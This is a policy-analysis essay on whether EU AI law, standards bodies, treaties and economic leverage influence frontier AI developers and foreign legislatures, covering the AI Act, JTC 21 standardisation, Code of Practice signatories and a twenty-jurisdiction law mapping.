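Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted both a de facto and a de jure effect for parts of the Act. They were most confident about products that EU safety law already covered, such as medical devices, because manufacturers usually make one version for the whole world and would have to repeat expensive trials for a second. They thought a de facto effect was likely for general-purpose models in some cases, depending on whether the final law covered such models, how large the market for high-risk uses became, and whether compliance required changes early in training. The law now covers these models, but people still disagree about what compliance requires.

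They expected the American federal government to copy little of the Act directly, and individual states, above all California, to copy more. They also thought the Act's most important effect might be to define what responsible AI development involves, even for countries that classified different systems as risky.

Alex Engler made a more cautious forecast in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022). Engler expected the Act to have a strong effect on platforms that connect users across borders. LinkedIn, for example, recommends job candidates using data from its whole network, so it would struggle to keep a separate European system. But a company that builds CV-screening software for one employer at a time already makes many different models, and it could apply EU rules only to those used in Europe. Even for regulated products, Engler thought Europe would not set the rules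 alone, because foreign manufacturers and governments would help shape the EU's technical standards.

The two forecasts differ on the rule that chatbots must identify themselves as machines. Engler expected most websites to show such a notice to everyone, because adding it costs almost nothing. Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure, because showing it only to Europeans also costs almost nothing. In the terms used above, G is barely higher than E, but V is tiny too, so the outcome depends on small things such as whether customers elsewhere come to see the notice as a sign of honesty.

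Both forecasts predate the Act's duties for frontier models, so neither covers them directly. But frontier models resemble Engler's LinkedIn example in that a developer usually trains one model and serves it to customers in many countries.

Almada, writing after the Act had become law, expected it to have less influence than the GDPR because it faces more competition as a template. Colorado and Brazil had drawn on it, but China was taking its own approach, and South Korea and Japan had avoided its stricter requirements. Almada also expected resistance, since companies that might have lobbied for EU-style rules abroad could lobby against them if they found the rules too burdensome or could limit their compliance to Europe. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* later reported that the Act had so far inspired few imitators.

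### Does compliance change the model?

For frontier developers, the dispute is mainly about divisibility, meaning whether a company can comply with one market's rules without applying them everywhere. Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing arguments. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argued in April 2026 that compliance is more divisible for AI rules than it was for the GDPR. To meet the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that collect and store data, and then had no economic reason to keep a weaker set for everyone else. An AI company can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the documents that go with it. European customers get full risk assessments and disclosures, and others get whatever their own law requires. Producing a second set of documents costs little because the company has already paid for the model, which is the expensive part.

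M. V. Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program in October 2025, argued that the safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model, not to the products built on it. Customising a model for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the Code would end up following it globally.

They disagree less about frontier models than this suggests. Christoph makes an exception for these models because reducing their risks may eventually require changing the models themselves. Christoph adds that the EU could then influence developers' practice only if it specified its requirements early enough.

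Some duties in the Code and the Act are hard to confine to Europe, while others are easy. A developer can't easily protect a model's weights from theft only in Europe, because a thief who copies them from a server in Texas has the same model as one who copies them in Dublin. Similarly, if a developer leaves a book out of the training data because of EU copyright law, the model lacks that book for users everywhere, unless the developer pays for a second training run. Reports to the AI Office, however, are easy to confine to Europe.

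Other duties are harder to classify. A developer could filter weapons-related requests for European users only, because filters work while the model is in use. But a weapon built elsewhere can still harm Europeans, so such a filter might not satisfy a law about systemic risk. A developer could also release a model in America first and finish its European evaluation later. But Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a company that finds a fault while complying with EU rules may feel compelled to fix it globally, particularly if American courts would expect it to have known about the fault. They also note that a company might instead keep its European product separate so that faults found there would not implicate its products elsewhere.

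Iradukunda seems closer to the truth about the safety and security measures, and Christoph about the paperwork. Indivisibility makes it likely that a developer will have one policy for the whole world, but that doesn't show that the EU changed the policy. Where the Code matches what developers were already doing, the EU can claim influence only for what it made them add.

Paperwork can also spread across borders. An earlier article, *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026), describes a developer choosing between compliance documents made for Europe alone and documents that other regulators could also use. If the AI Office required every report to state which version the developer tested, what access the evaluators had and which methods they used, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could rely on the same report. If it accepted reports in any form, each country would design its own template,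 and the developer might have to prepare five packages. Christoph thinks a shared report would appeal most to countries that import AI. Countries that hope to build their own AI industry may prefer to develop their own testing, even at a higher cost.

### Pressure or persuasion

ITIF calls the spread of EU digital rules to poorer countries "regulatory imperialism". These countries have no vote on EU law, but many depend on European trade and investment, and the European Commission alone decides whether their privacy laws are adequate. ITIF counted 16 adequacy decisions in force as of January 2026, of which only two, for Argentina and Uruguay, covered countries in the Global South. India, Kenya, Brazil and South Africa had passed GDPR-style laws without receiving one. The EU had supported Kenya's bill and later presented it as a model.

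This is good evidence of unequal bargaining power, but the evidence of economic harm is weaker. ITIF cites a study that attributes a 9.1 percent fall in South Africa's gross output to restrictions on data flows between 2013 and 2018, yet the GDPR took effect only at the end of that period. ITIF also blames the GDPR for laws that make companies store data locally. Siegmann and Anderljung treat local storage as an idea that some in the EU considered in 2013, and argue that requiring it would weaken the Brussels effect by forcing companies to separate their European operations.

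Almada's partial reply is that legislators elsewhere can still choose a different approach, as Japan and South Korea did on AI. A poor country may have less freedom to do this than Japan, though even Japan had to accept supplementary privacy rules to get its adequacy decision. The AI Act puts less pressure on governments than the GDPR did, because a country that declines to copy it does not lose a special trading status. A country without its own AI law still has to live with rules made by others, because American or Chinese companies chose the defaults of the models its citizens use, and it has no vote on those either.

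A purely de facto effect would leave foreign legislatures free to write their own laws, though their citizens might pay more for a model or lose features because of EU decisions. Where governments copy the Act under pressure, the EU may gain little. Almada notes that many countries lack the technical and legal expertise to apply the provisions on general-purpose models, and a government that passed them mainly to please a trading partner would have little reason to pay for that expertise.

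## The case that standards bodies, testing institutes and alliances set the norms

Laws such as the AI Act leave much of the detail to others. The Act requires companies that sell high-risk software, such as a program that screens job applicants, to manage its risks and use suitable data, but it doesn't specify how much bias is too much. Technical committees have to decide that, while testing institutes and international agreements settle other details. If norms are set this way, a country can influence them by sending well-prepared people to meetings, which costs far less than training a frontier model.

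### How a standard gains legal force

Since 1985, EU legislators have written the essential requirements for products and left the technical detail to European standards called harmonised standards. Anyone who follows these standards is legally presumed to comply with the requirements. The European Commission described the five steps of this process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

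1. The Commission sends a formal request. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, for AI standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and quality management. It replaced the request in June 2025.
2. A joint committee of the two organisations, JTC 21, writes a draft. Its experts join through national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. Commission officials attend and advise but have no vote.
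3. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to public comment, and the national bodies then vote on it. If they approve it, CEN and CENELEC publish it.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the law. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. From then on, the authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the matching part of the law. Member states and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can then withdraw the citation.

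A company may ignore the standard and prove its compliance another way, but few are likely to do so. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, predicts in its investigation *Bias baked in* (2025) that most companies selling AI systems in the EU will follow the standards because that is the easiest way to obey the law.

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and it can write its own "common specifications" if the committee's work is deficient, but it cannot rewrite the standard's technical content. It has therefore watched the committee, JTC 21, more closely than usual. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems, including with how detailed the requirements were.

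### The international committee

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) do similar work worldwide through their joint subcommittee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Hennessy and Mügge report in *European standardization in flux* that 51 countries take part, including the United States and China, and 26 others observe. By November 2025 SC 42 had published or begun 82 AI standards, about twice as many as JTC 21.

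Governments do not have to adopt ISO standards, but these standards can enter national law in several ways. Legislators can refer to them in statutes. World Trade Organization rules encourage members to base technical regulations on international standards, though with broad exceptions. CEN and CENELEC can adopt an ISO or IEC text as a European standard, with or without changes. Members of SC 42 can therefore influence rules in countries that would never copy an EU law.

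The subcommittee's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard published in 2023. It covers how an organisation runs its AI work, for instance how it assigns responsibilities and reviews risks, but doesn't limit what a model may do. The Commission decided that following it would not satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 is mainly about risks to the organisation, while the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights.

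Hennessy and Mügge report that members of JTC 21 challenged ISO's definition of risk and that work then began on amending the international standard to fit the Act. This is a promising example of Europeans influencing a global AI text without the backing of a frontier developer. But the account relies largely on interviews with two JTC 21 members, and starting an amendment is much easier than getting the other countries to agree to it.

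### Why early participants win

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that some countries' companies get the international standards they want more often because they hear about proposals early and can speak through a national body with a single, coherent position. Market power and technical skill, they argue, are not enough to explain the difference. ISO and IEC usually produce one standard for each subject, so a company that loses the argument may have to redesign its products. Hearing about a proposal early matters because a draft is hard to change once other members have agreed to it.

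On this theory, Europe should do well. Most European countries have one main standards body, which collects the views of industry and presents them internationally. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations and only a weak coordinator. Büthe and Mattli surveyed companies and found that European ones did tend to be better informed and more influential in setting product standards.

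The theory suggests that a country can gain influence by organising well, even if it doesn't build the technology. But in AI, the companies that build models can also be the earliest participants. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and "set the frame", much as Anthropic's safety policy became a template for Californian law.

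Large companies can also get around the national structure that Büthe and Mattli describe by joining the national delegations of several EU countries where they have offices. One anonymous expert recalled seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to support much the same view, and later realising that they all had the same manager.

### Who has the seats

JTC 21 has more than 1,000 experts, but CEN and CENELEC do not publish their names or employers. Corporate Europe Observatory searched online, mainly on LinkedIn, and found 143 people who said they were involved. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55 percent of the group. Another 16 percent came from universities and think tanks, and 9 percent from civil society. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones, including four each from Microsoft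 and IBM. Huawei, the only Chinese company, also had four.

The Commission instead cites a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent to members in March 2025. Civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in its results. Neither figure covers all the experts. Those who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn may be more likely than others to work for companies or consultancies, and some of the questionnaire's independents may be consultants with corporate clients. Two months before the questionnaire, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority.

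Counting seats can also mislead, because the person who runs a working group may have more influence than several ordinary members. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association that represents small firms, convenes the JTC 21 group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. American technology companies therefore have many participants but do not lead all of the committee's work.

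China's role is harder to judge. Its government openly wants to make rules, no longer just follow them. Hennessy and Mügge note that researchers have paid particular attention to China's growing presence in ISO and IEC, but other studies of digital standards have found that Europeans and North Americans still have more influence.

The EU has tried to limit foreign and corporate control. It left a third European organisation, ETSI, out of its main request for AI standards after complaining that some multinationals had more votes there than the bodies representing everyone else. Under a 2022 regulation, only national standards bodies can make decisions on standards the Commission has requested. Karen Yeung and a co-author, Shaw, want to go further and have the Commission take charge of politically contested digital standards by issuing common specifications, according to the University of Birmingham's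 *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*.

The Commission has resisted demands to name the experts, saying it does not hold a list of their employers and that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with their own rules. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

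### Late standards, and none for frontier models

So far, JTC 21 has affected the AI Act mostly through its delays. It missed the Commission's first deadline for the standards, April 2025, and then the revised one, August 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC suspended their normal consensus procedure for the six most delayed drafts and gave them to a small drafting group. The American standards body and several European ones expressed concern. Hennessy and Mügge call the step unprecedented and warn that such interference could damage trust in European standards.

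European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, that month. A year earlier, their joint committee, JTC 21, had planned 31. Companies that follow the published standard will not be presumed to comply with the Act until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The EU gave the delay in standards as one reason for postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

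None of these standards is for frontier models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. It presents the Code of Practice as a comparable tool, but European Parliament Research notes that only harmonised standards create the presumption of conformity. A frontier developer can adopt ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard does not specify which dangerous capabilities to test for or when a model is too risky to release.

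Few companies seem to use the international standards either. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) draws on interviews with 50 experts about how standards bodies work and who follows their standards. ISO/IEC 42001 was starting to attract users, including Anthropic, but the interviewees called it an exception. No public dataset records who adopts which standard, so how widely it is used is unknown.

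The reason may be that safety standards do not spread on their own. A railway that ignores the standard gauge cannot run its trains on a neighbour's track, so it has a strong reason to adopt it. An AI model works whether or not its developer follows a safety standard, so the developer needs another motive, such as a law, its reputation or customer demand. In some industries a dominant buyer can insist that suppliers get certified, but Roberts and Ziosi think this is less likely for AI because its customers are spread across so many industries.

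They conclude that traditional standards bodies should not try to "standardise the frontier". These bodies have good reputations and wide membership, but they are slow, so they should concentrate on established problems and leave new technical ones to faster organisations, such as the AI security institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Both already publish guidance and benchmarks that work much like standards. The case study was bias in language models, but slowness is probably a bigger problem for tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks.

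Testing institutes have a plausible role in setting norms. If Britain's institute develops a good test, a standards body could adopt it and a regulator could require it. But an institute needs models to develop its tests on, and Britain's gets them only if developers agree.

### Whether experts need builders at home

A Commission official told Hennessy and Mügge that substance and knowledge, not political pressure, win arguments in standard-setting. If people acquire that knowledge mainly by building models, countries with developers have an advantage on the committees. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) makes this argument from the perspective of poorer countries. It argues that a few states have a dominant voice in technical standards and governance norms because they have the leading companies and research institutions, while other countries have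 to use models designed without them in mind.

How far this is true depends on the subject of the standard. A group writing rules on quality management needs people who understand audits, product safety and the businesses that use AI, and Europe has plenty of them. Philips, which makes medical equipment, and DEKRA, which inspects and certifies products, have people on JTC 21. A group deciding how to test whether a model can help someone build biological weapons would need people who have worked closely with the most capable models. Europeans employed by American developers have that experience, but they would usually represent their employers.

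Europe has also influenced the vocabulary of AI policy without building frontier models. An EU expert group promoted the term "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and it has since appeared in the OECD's AI recommendations and in ISO documents. But the term is vague enough that a company could adopt it without changing its practices.

A lack of money and coordination may be holding Europe back more than a lack of frontier model builders. A forum convened by the Commission named funding as one root cause of the EU's weak participation in international standard-setting. The Commission gives the four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups about €4.2 million a year in total, to cover standards on every subject. Some ISO and IEC committees have refused to admit three of the four. Each participating country has one vote on SC 42, so European countries have many,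 but Hennessy and Mügge find that they coordinate little. More money for experts and travel would help, though it would not provide access to unreleased models.

### Governments that learn from one another

In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum doubts that any one government will set the global standard for AI. The paper applies experimentalist governance, Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of how independent governments deal with a shared problem when nobody knows the best solution. Each government tries its own approach, watches how the others do, and copies what seems to work. Their rules may become more alike over time or stay different where conditions differ.

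Crum thinks AI fits this description because its risks are unusually uncertain. Companies may want regulation, since customers are more likely to buy AI they trust. The AI Act is also better suited to learning than to copying, because it mostly sets out procedures and contains two rival models of regulation. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while the AI Office in Brussels supervises general-purpose models. Crum thinks one approach may eventually prevail.

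This theory is encouraging for middle powers. It implies that a government that tries a rule and publishes good evidence about the results can influence others, whatever the size of its market or AI industry. But the theory is hard to test, because it allows for both agreement and lasting disagreement. For example, the EU's decision to postpone its high-risk rules could count as learning from experience or as the result of missed deadlines.

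Crum's account also fits AI applications better than frontier models. Crum expects a fragmented market in which customers can easily replace one model with another. That may be right for hiring software, but only a few companies train the most capable models, and governments cannot learn much about those models' risks unless the companies share information.

### Treaties, summits and the Manchester Compact

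Governments can also agree on norms directly. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, drew up the first binding international treaty on AI. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it when it opened for signature in September 2024. Parties must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when their public authorities use AI, but they have wide discretion over how to deal with private companies. The treaty does not cover national defence, and it binds only states that ratify it. Countries without frontier developers thus helped write a treaty that the United States signed, but the US government can still decide how far to constrain American developers.

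Summits have produced wider but weaker agreements. A middle power can use them to bring together the governments of countries that build frontier models, but it cannot make those governments agree. Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Companies used the Seoul summit six months later to publish their safety commitments. In Paris in February 2025, China and every EU member state supported a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined to sign.

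On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced, in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, that Britain would try again, using its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible place for it because the United States and China are both members, and their governments can bind most frontier developers. But the compact is still only a proposal, and because the G20 works by consensus, either country could block it or insist on vaguer wording.

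### Bargaining with machines and data centres

Persuasion might work better if middle powers had something the builders needed. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, argues that they do. The chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, where ASML makes lithography machines, and through Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. If these countries worked together, they could make it damaging for Washington to cut them off from American models.

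Europe could gain further leverage by building data centres, because developers are short of computing capacity. In March 2026 Anthropic tightened usage limits for paying customers at busy times, and its deal to rent capacity from xAI costs $1.25 billion a month. Shamir argues that a developer dependent on European data centres, staff and revenue would have to treat Europe as a partner. Europe would first have to deal with high energy prices, slow planning and fragmented capital markets. Shamir sees all this as a supplement to building European frontier models, not a replacement, but admits that those models' near-term prospects look poor.

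An unsigned reader comment below the article objects that control depends on legal jurisdiction, regardless of where the servers are. The American order of June 2026 applied even to foreign nationals working inside American laboratories. Anthropic obeyed because it is an American company, and presumably would have done so even if its models had been running in Frankfurt. Shamir mentions that Washington let Nvidia sell chips to China because the market was so important, but the commenter replies that this only delayed the controls.

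The objection is right about who can switch a model off, but Shamir's argument is mainly about what doing so would cost. A government might hesitate to give an order that left its own companies paying for idle data centres abroad. Hosting therefore offers some deterrence against a shutdown but doesn't rule one out. It also creates a new dependence, since Europe would have committed land and electricity to facilities that an American order could make useless to Europeans.

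The same principle of jurisdiction makes ASML a better bargaining chip, because the Dutch government can decide whether to license its exports. But European control is incomplete, because ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, which puts part of its production under American law. Withholding machines would also work slowly, because chip factories could keep using the ones they have, and it would eventually hurt European companies that need the chips.

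This kind of leverage is better suited to securing access than to spreading norms. Shamir wants to use it mainly to keep American models available in Europe. A government could instead demand that developers submit to European safety tests in return for machines or electricity, but it would then have less to bargain with when it needed access. It would also still need the experts in the institutes and committees to tell it which tests to ask for.

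## Has EU law changed what developers and other countries do?

The EU has already tried to influence developers by law, without having a frontier developer of its own or bargaining over lithography machines. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. That is long enough to look for changes in what companies and foreign legislatures do, but the record is still short. Much of the evidence is about what companies write, which is easier to observe than how they train and release models.

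### Companies that mention the Act

The most widely quoted evidence of a worldwide effect comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which collects data on how companies use and govern AI. The Foundation analysed 2,973 companies and found that 47 percent of those that cite the EU AI Act in their AI governance disclosures are based outside the EU (Hajdari, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*). It describes this as evidence of a Brussels effect.

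The percentage sounds large, but few companies are behind it. Only 13 percent of the sample had a formal AI governance framework, which is about 386 companies. Of those, 53 percent cited the Act, or about 205. The number of citing companies based outside the EU is therefore

2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96,

or 3 percent of the sample. American companies make up 35 percent of this group, so about 34 companies, of which perhaps 18 are in information technology. The Foundation itself says that the effect "is not yet broad-based".

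Even the 13 percent is uncertain. The same project produced an earlier report, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026). According to Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report*, only 10 percent of the 3,000 companies it covered had publicly committed to an AI governance framework. With that figure, the calculation would give about 74 companies instead of 96, although the two reports may not count frameworks the same way.

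Hajdari writes that nearly half the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. But the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) explains that a foreign headquarters does not exempt a company. The Act also covers companies abroad whose AI output is used in the EU, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Artificial intelligence*. An American company that uses AI to rank applicants for a job in Frankfurt could therefore fall under it. Some of the 96 companies probably cite the Act because they have to obey it, so the number that follow it voluntarily is smaller, and nobody has counted them.

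Hajdari reports that companies that mention the Act tend to have an AI plan, board oversight and some openness about their data, and that the foreign ones do better on these measures than the European ones. This does not show that the Act caused these practices, because a large company with a compliance department is more likely both to cite the Act and to have its board discuss AI. More demanding practices are rare. Only 12.4 percent of all the companies studied require a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how to do it. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four check whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

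The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article about the same data, is more optimistic about the Act's reach. But it accepts that mentions in company policies are not the real test. It also notes that some American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services. A company can cite the AI Act in its annual report and still change only its European services.

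Very few companies train frontier models, so a survey of nearly 3,000 companies mostly covers businesses that buy AI. It provides little evidence about whether the EU has changed what OpenAI or Google does.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is more informative about developers, because it sets specific requirements for them and they could refuse to sign. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that there were 26 early signatories in August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, though it warned that some signatories might not appear on the list immediately. The large American companies that Kroet named as early signatories were all still on the list.

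| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, ServiceNow, Writer, Cohere, Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, Linagora, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not listed | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot |

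The main non-signatories are Chinese developers of open-weight models. They may have refused to sign, or they may just prefer to show compliance another way. Meta, by contrast, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

Signing the Code commits a company to things that the Act leaves open. The Act requires providers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but Schwab and colleagues point out that this sets no deadline. The Code sets one, so Anthropic has a reporting deadline in Europe that Meta does not.

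This is a real but modest commitment by American companies to a bloc with no frontier developer. How much else the Code added is less clear, since its safety chapter resembles policies that several signatories already had. The EU also has no easy way to extend the Code to companies that didn't sign, because a 2026 amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, removed the Commission's power to give such a code general validity across the EU.

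### Looking for a changed model

If a company changed a model for users everywhere because of an EU rule, that would be much stronger evidence than a signature. Clear examples are scarce, and each of the best candidates either has another explanation or didn't involve changing the model.

Leading developers did not voluntarily publish summaries of their training data before EU law required them to, so if they now published detailed ones, the law would be the likely reason. In January 2026, however, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions, while Hugging Face, an American company that hosts and develops open models, had published detailed summaries. The Commission could not yet fine anyone. In August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques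 de sécurité* reported that many developers had still provided little or no information.

So the rule requiring training-data summaries had little effect before enforcement began, at least on the developers that mattered most. If enforcement works, people outside Europe would benefit too, because a novelist in São Paulo can read a summary that a company publishes to comply with EU law. But a summary only describes the training data, so a developer could comply fully and still train its next model on the same books.

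Labels on AI-generated content are a more promising case. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required companies to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. More than 180 organisations signed a separate EU code on labelling, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. One signatory, OpenAI, said it uses two marking systems and has extended them to audio. It plans to cover other formats, including text, as standards mature.

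A company might prefer to apply an invisible watermark everywhere, since doing so costs little and a recording made in Canada can easily end up in Europe. If OpenAI marks audio for all its users, and did so sooner because of the Act, this would be a small de facto effect, but neither point is established. Both marking systems are older than the new rules, and OpenAI had its own reasons to use them, such as helping people recognise fakes.

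The dispute over Grok, xAI's model, shows how a company can combine a global restriction with a local one. In January 2026, users of the social network X were using Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer let any user edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. X also said it would stop people generating images of real people in underwear or swimwear, but only in jurisdictions where such images are illegal.

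The EU deserves little credit for the global restriction. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and British and Californian authorities were investigating. The Commission had ordered X to keep relevant documents, but it opened its formal investigation only on 26 January, and it acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The country-by-country restriction is evidence against the idea that complying in one place forces a company to comply everywhere. X could apply that restriction by location because it could block requests without retraining the model.

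The EU has since addressed this problem in the Digital Omnibus. From 2 December 2026, according to 高, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. Companies could respond by removing the ability from their models or by blocking European users. Only removing it would protect people elsewhere, and it is too early to know which companies will choose.

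### What other governments have copied

Schwab and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on whether other middle powers have followed the EU. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers examined the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions. They extracted every provision in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models or checking claims about them, prohibiting particular uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They relied on the original texts, and local or subject experts reviewed the findings. They also recorded 205 completed searches that found nothing.

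Researchers found 382 provisions in 101 documents, but only 85, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea 8. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, including France and Germany, which rely on EU law.

Most of the binding rules outside the EU do not apply to companies that build general-purpose models. Britain's twelve binding rules are in two laws, one on online safety and one on crime and policing. Brazil's are in its criminal, electoral and judicial rules. One Brazilian rule requires courts to audit the AI they use and report certain failures within 72 hours. It is stricter than most AI rules, but it applies to the courts rather than to developers such as OpenAI.

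Binding rules are scarcest for testing. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation or verification, six of them binding. They state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on a model developer to evaluate its models, but their detailed results include two binding provisions that reach the developer, one in the EU Act and the other in Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 AI law. At most one other jurisdiction in the sample, then, has such a duty. The sample leaves out the United States, so it does not count SB 53, RAISE or the Illinois requirement for outside evaluation.

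The study has other limits. Its four areas and its definition of general-purpose AI draw partly on the EU Act, so the EU was bound to look complete. The researchers also chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately. They counted what texts require, not what companies do, which can mislead. Japan, for example, has no binding provisions in the sample, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

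### South Korea and the unfinished bills

South Korea is the best example of a country outside the EU with a similar law. South Korea and the EU are the only jurisdictions in the sample that use a computing threshold to decide which models to regulate, and both let officials designate models. South Korea also requires AI companies to assess and manage risks. It adopted these rules voluntarily, and none of its developers had crossed California's threshold for a frontier model.

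But the details are different. South Korea seems to have combined a European idea with an American number, setting its threshold at 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU's figure and the same as California's. A model must also be among the most advanced and meet a test of how severe its effects could be. In the EU, crossing the threshold is enough to put a model in the upper tier, unless the provider successfully contests the presumption of systemic risk. Mistral's Large 4 would probably be in the EU's upper tier but not South Korea's. The South Korean law names no catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and creates no channel for reporting serious incidents, although the government was consulting on further rules when the mapping ended.

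Other supposed imitators have mostly not finished legislating.

| Jurisdiction | State of general AI law in mid-2026 | Binding duties on model developers to assess or test models |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Law and implementing decree in force | Risk assessment, and by one reading evaluation |
| Brazil | Bill in committee for more than three years | None |
| Chile | Bill before the legislature since 2024 | None |
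| Kenya | Bill in committee | None |
| Nigeria | Bill in committee | None |
| Canada | No general AI law | None |

An expert told Schwab and colleagues that the Chilean government's revised bill followed the Act closely, and that universities, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. The government that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill, and two experts expected it to go no further in its present form. The Act evidently influenced how Chilean officials drafted the bill, but so far it has not changed Chilean law or anything for developers.

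CEPA named Canada and Brazil as the major economies moving closest to the EU's approach, but Brazil's bill is still unfinished and Canada's never became law. An expert on Canada now expects no general AI law there, because the government's priority is to help companies turn research into products. The main frontier developers signed the EU's code but, according to the same expert, have not signed Canada's voluntary one. Market size may explain some of this difference, but the binding law behind the EU's code probably explains more.

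Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills with some of the most demanding duties for model providers in the sample. If their parliaments pass them, the overall pattern will change, but that alone will not show that the EU influenced the bills. Both countries' bills would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, an idea that Schwab and colleagues trace to financial and standards regulation.

Governments that have borrowed from the Act have mainly taken its category of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit. Schwab and colleagues found that no other jurisdiction in the sample had adopted the Act's classification of general-purpose models by name. Even the term is uncommon, as only eight of the 52 definitions they collected define "general-purpose AI", compared with 27 that define "generative AI". Other countries have therefore copied the EU's most distinctive contribution to governing frontier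 models the least, though South Korea is a partial exception.

The Act's legal reach may reduce other countries' need to copy it. Switzerland has no general AI law, and an expert reviewer attributed this to its reliance on the EU Act applying to companies across the border. If Swiss users already benefit from European safety testing, the Swiss parliament has less need to pass its own law. Switzerland would then appear as a failure of the Brussels effect in a count of foreign laws, even though its lack of a law may be a sign that the Act works.

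Someone who looks only at what companies do might also credit EU law with changes that had other causes. Chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI, as the EU AI Act requires in Europe. But according to an expert on Chilean regulation, they began to do so after Chile's own consumer agency recommended it. Companies had at first resisted the recommendation.

### Leicht's objection

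Schwab and colleagues wrote partly in response to Anton Leicht, who thinks middle powers have overestimated what their laws can do to frontier developers. In their summary, he argues that the AI Act has faltered, with repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement, and that treaties cannot bind an American government that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. He also argues that EU technology rules once spread partly because few politicians elsewhere paid attention to them, but that politicians now pay attention to AI. Leicht concludes that middle powers should concentrate on how people and organisations use AI.

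Of the 127 prohibitions in the mapping, 90 forbid a use (such as making sexual images of someone without consent), 24 forbid a capability, and 13 forbid a harmful result. Outside the EU and South Korea, almost no rule requires a model's developer to do anything before releasing it.

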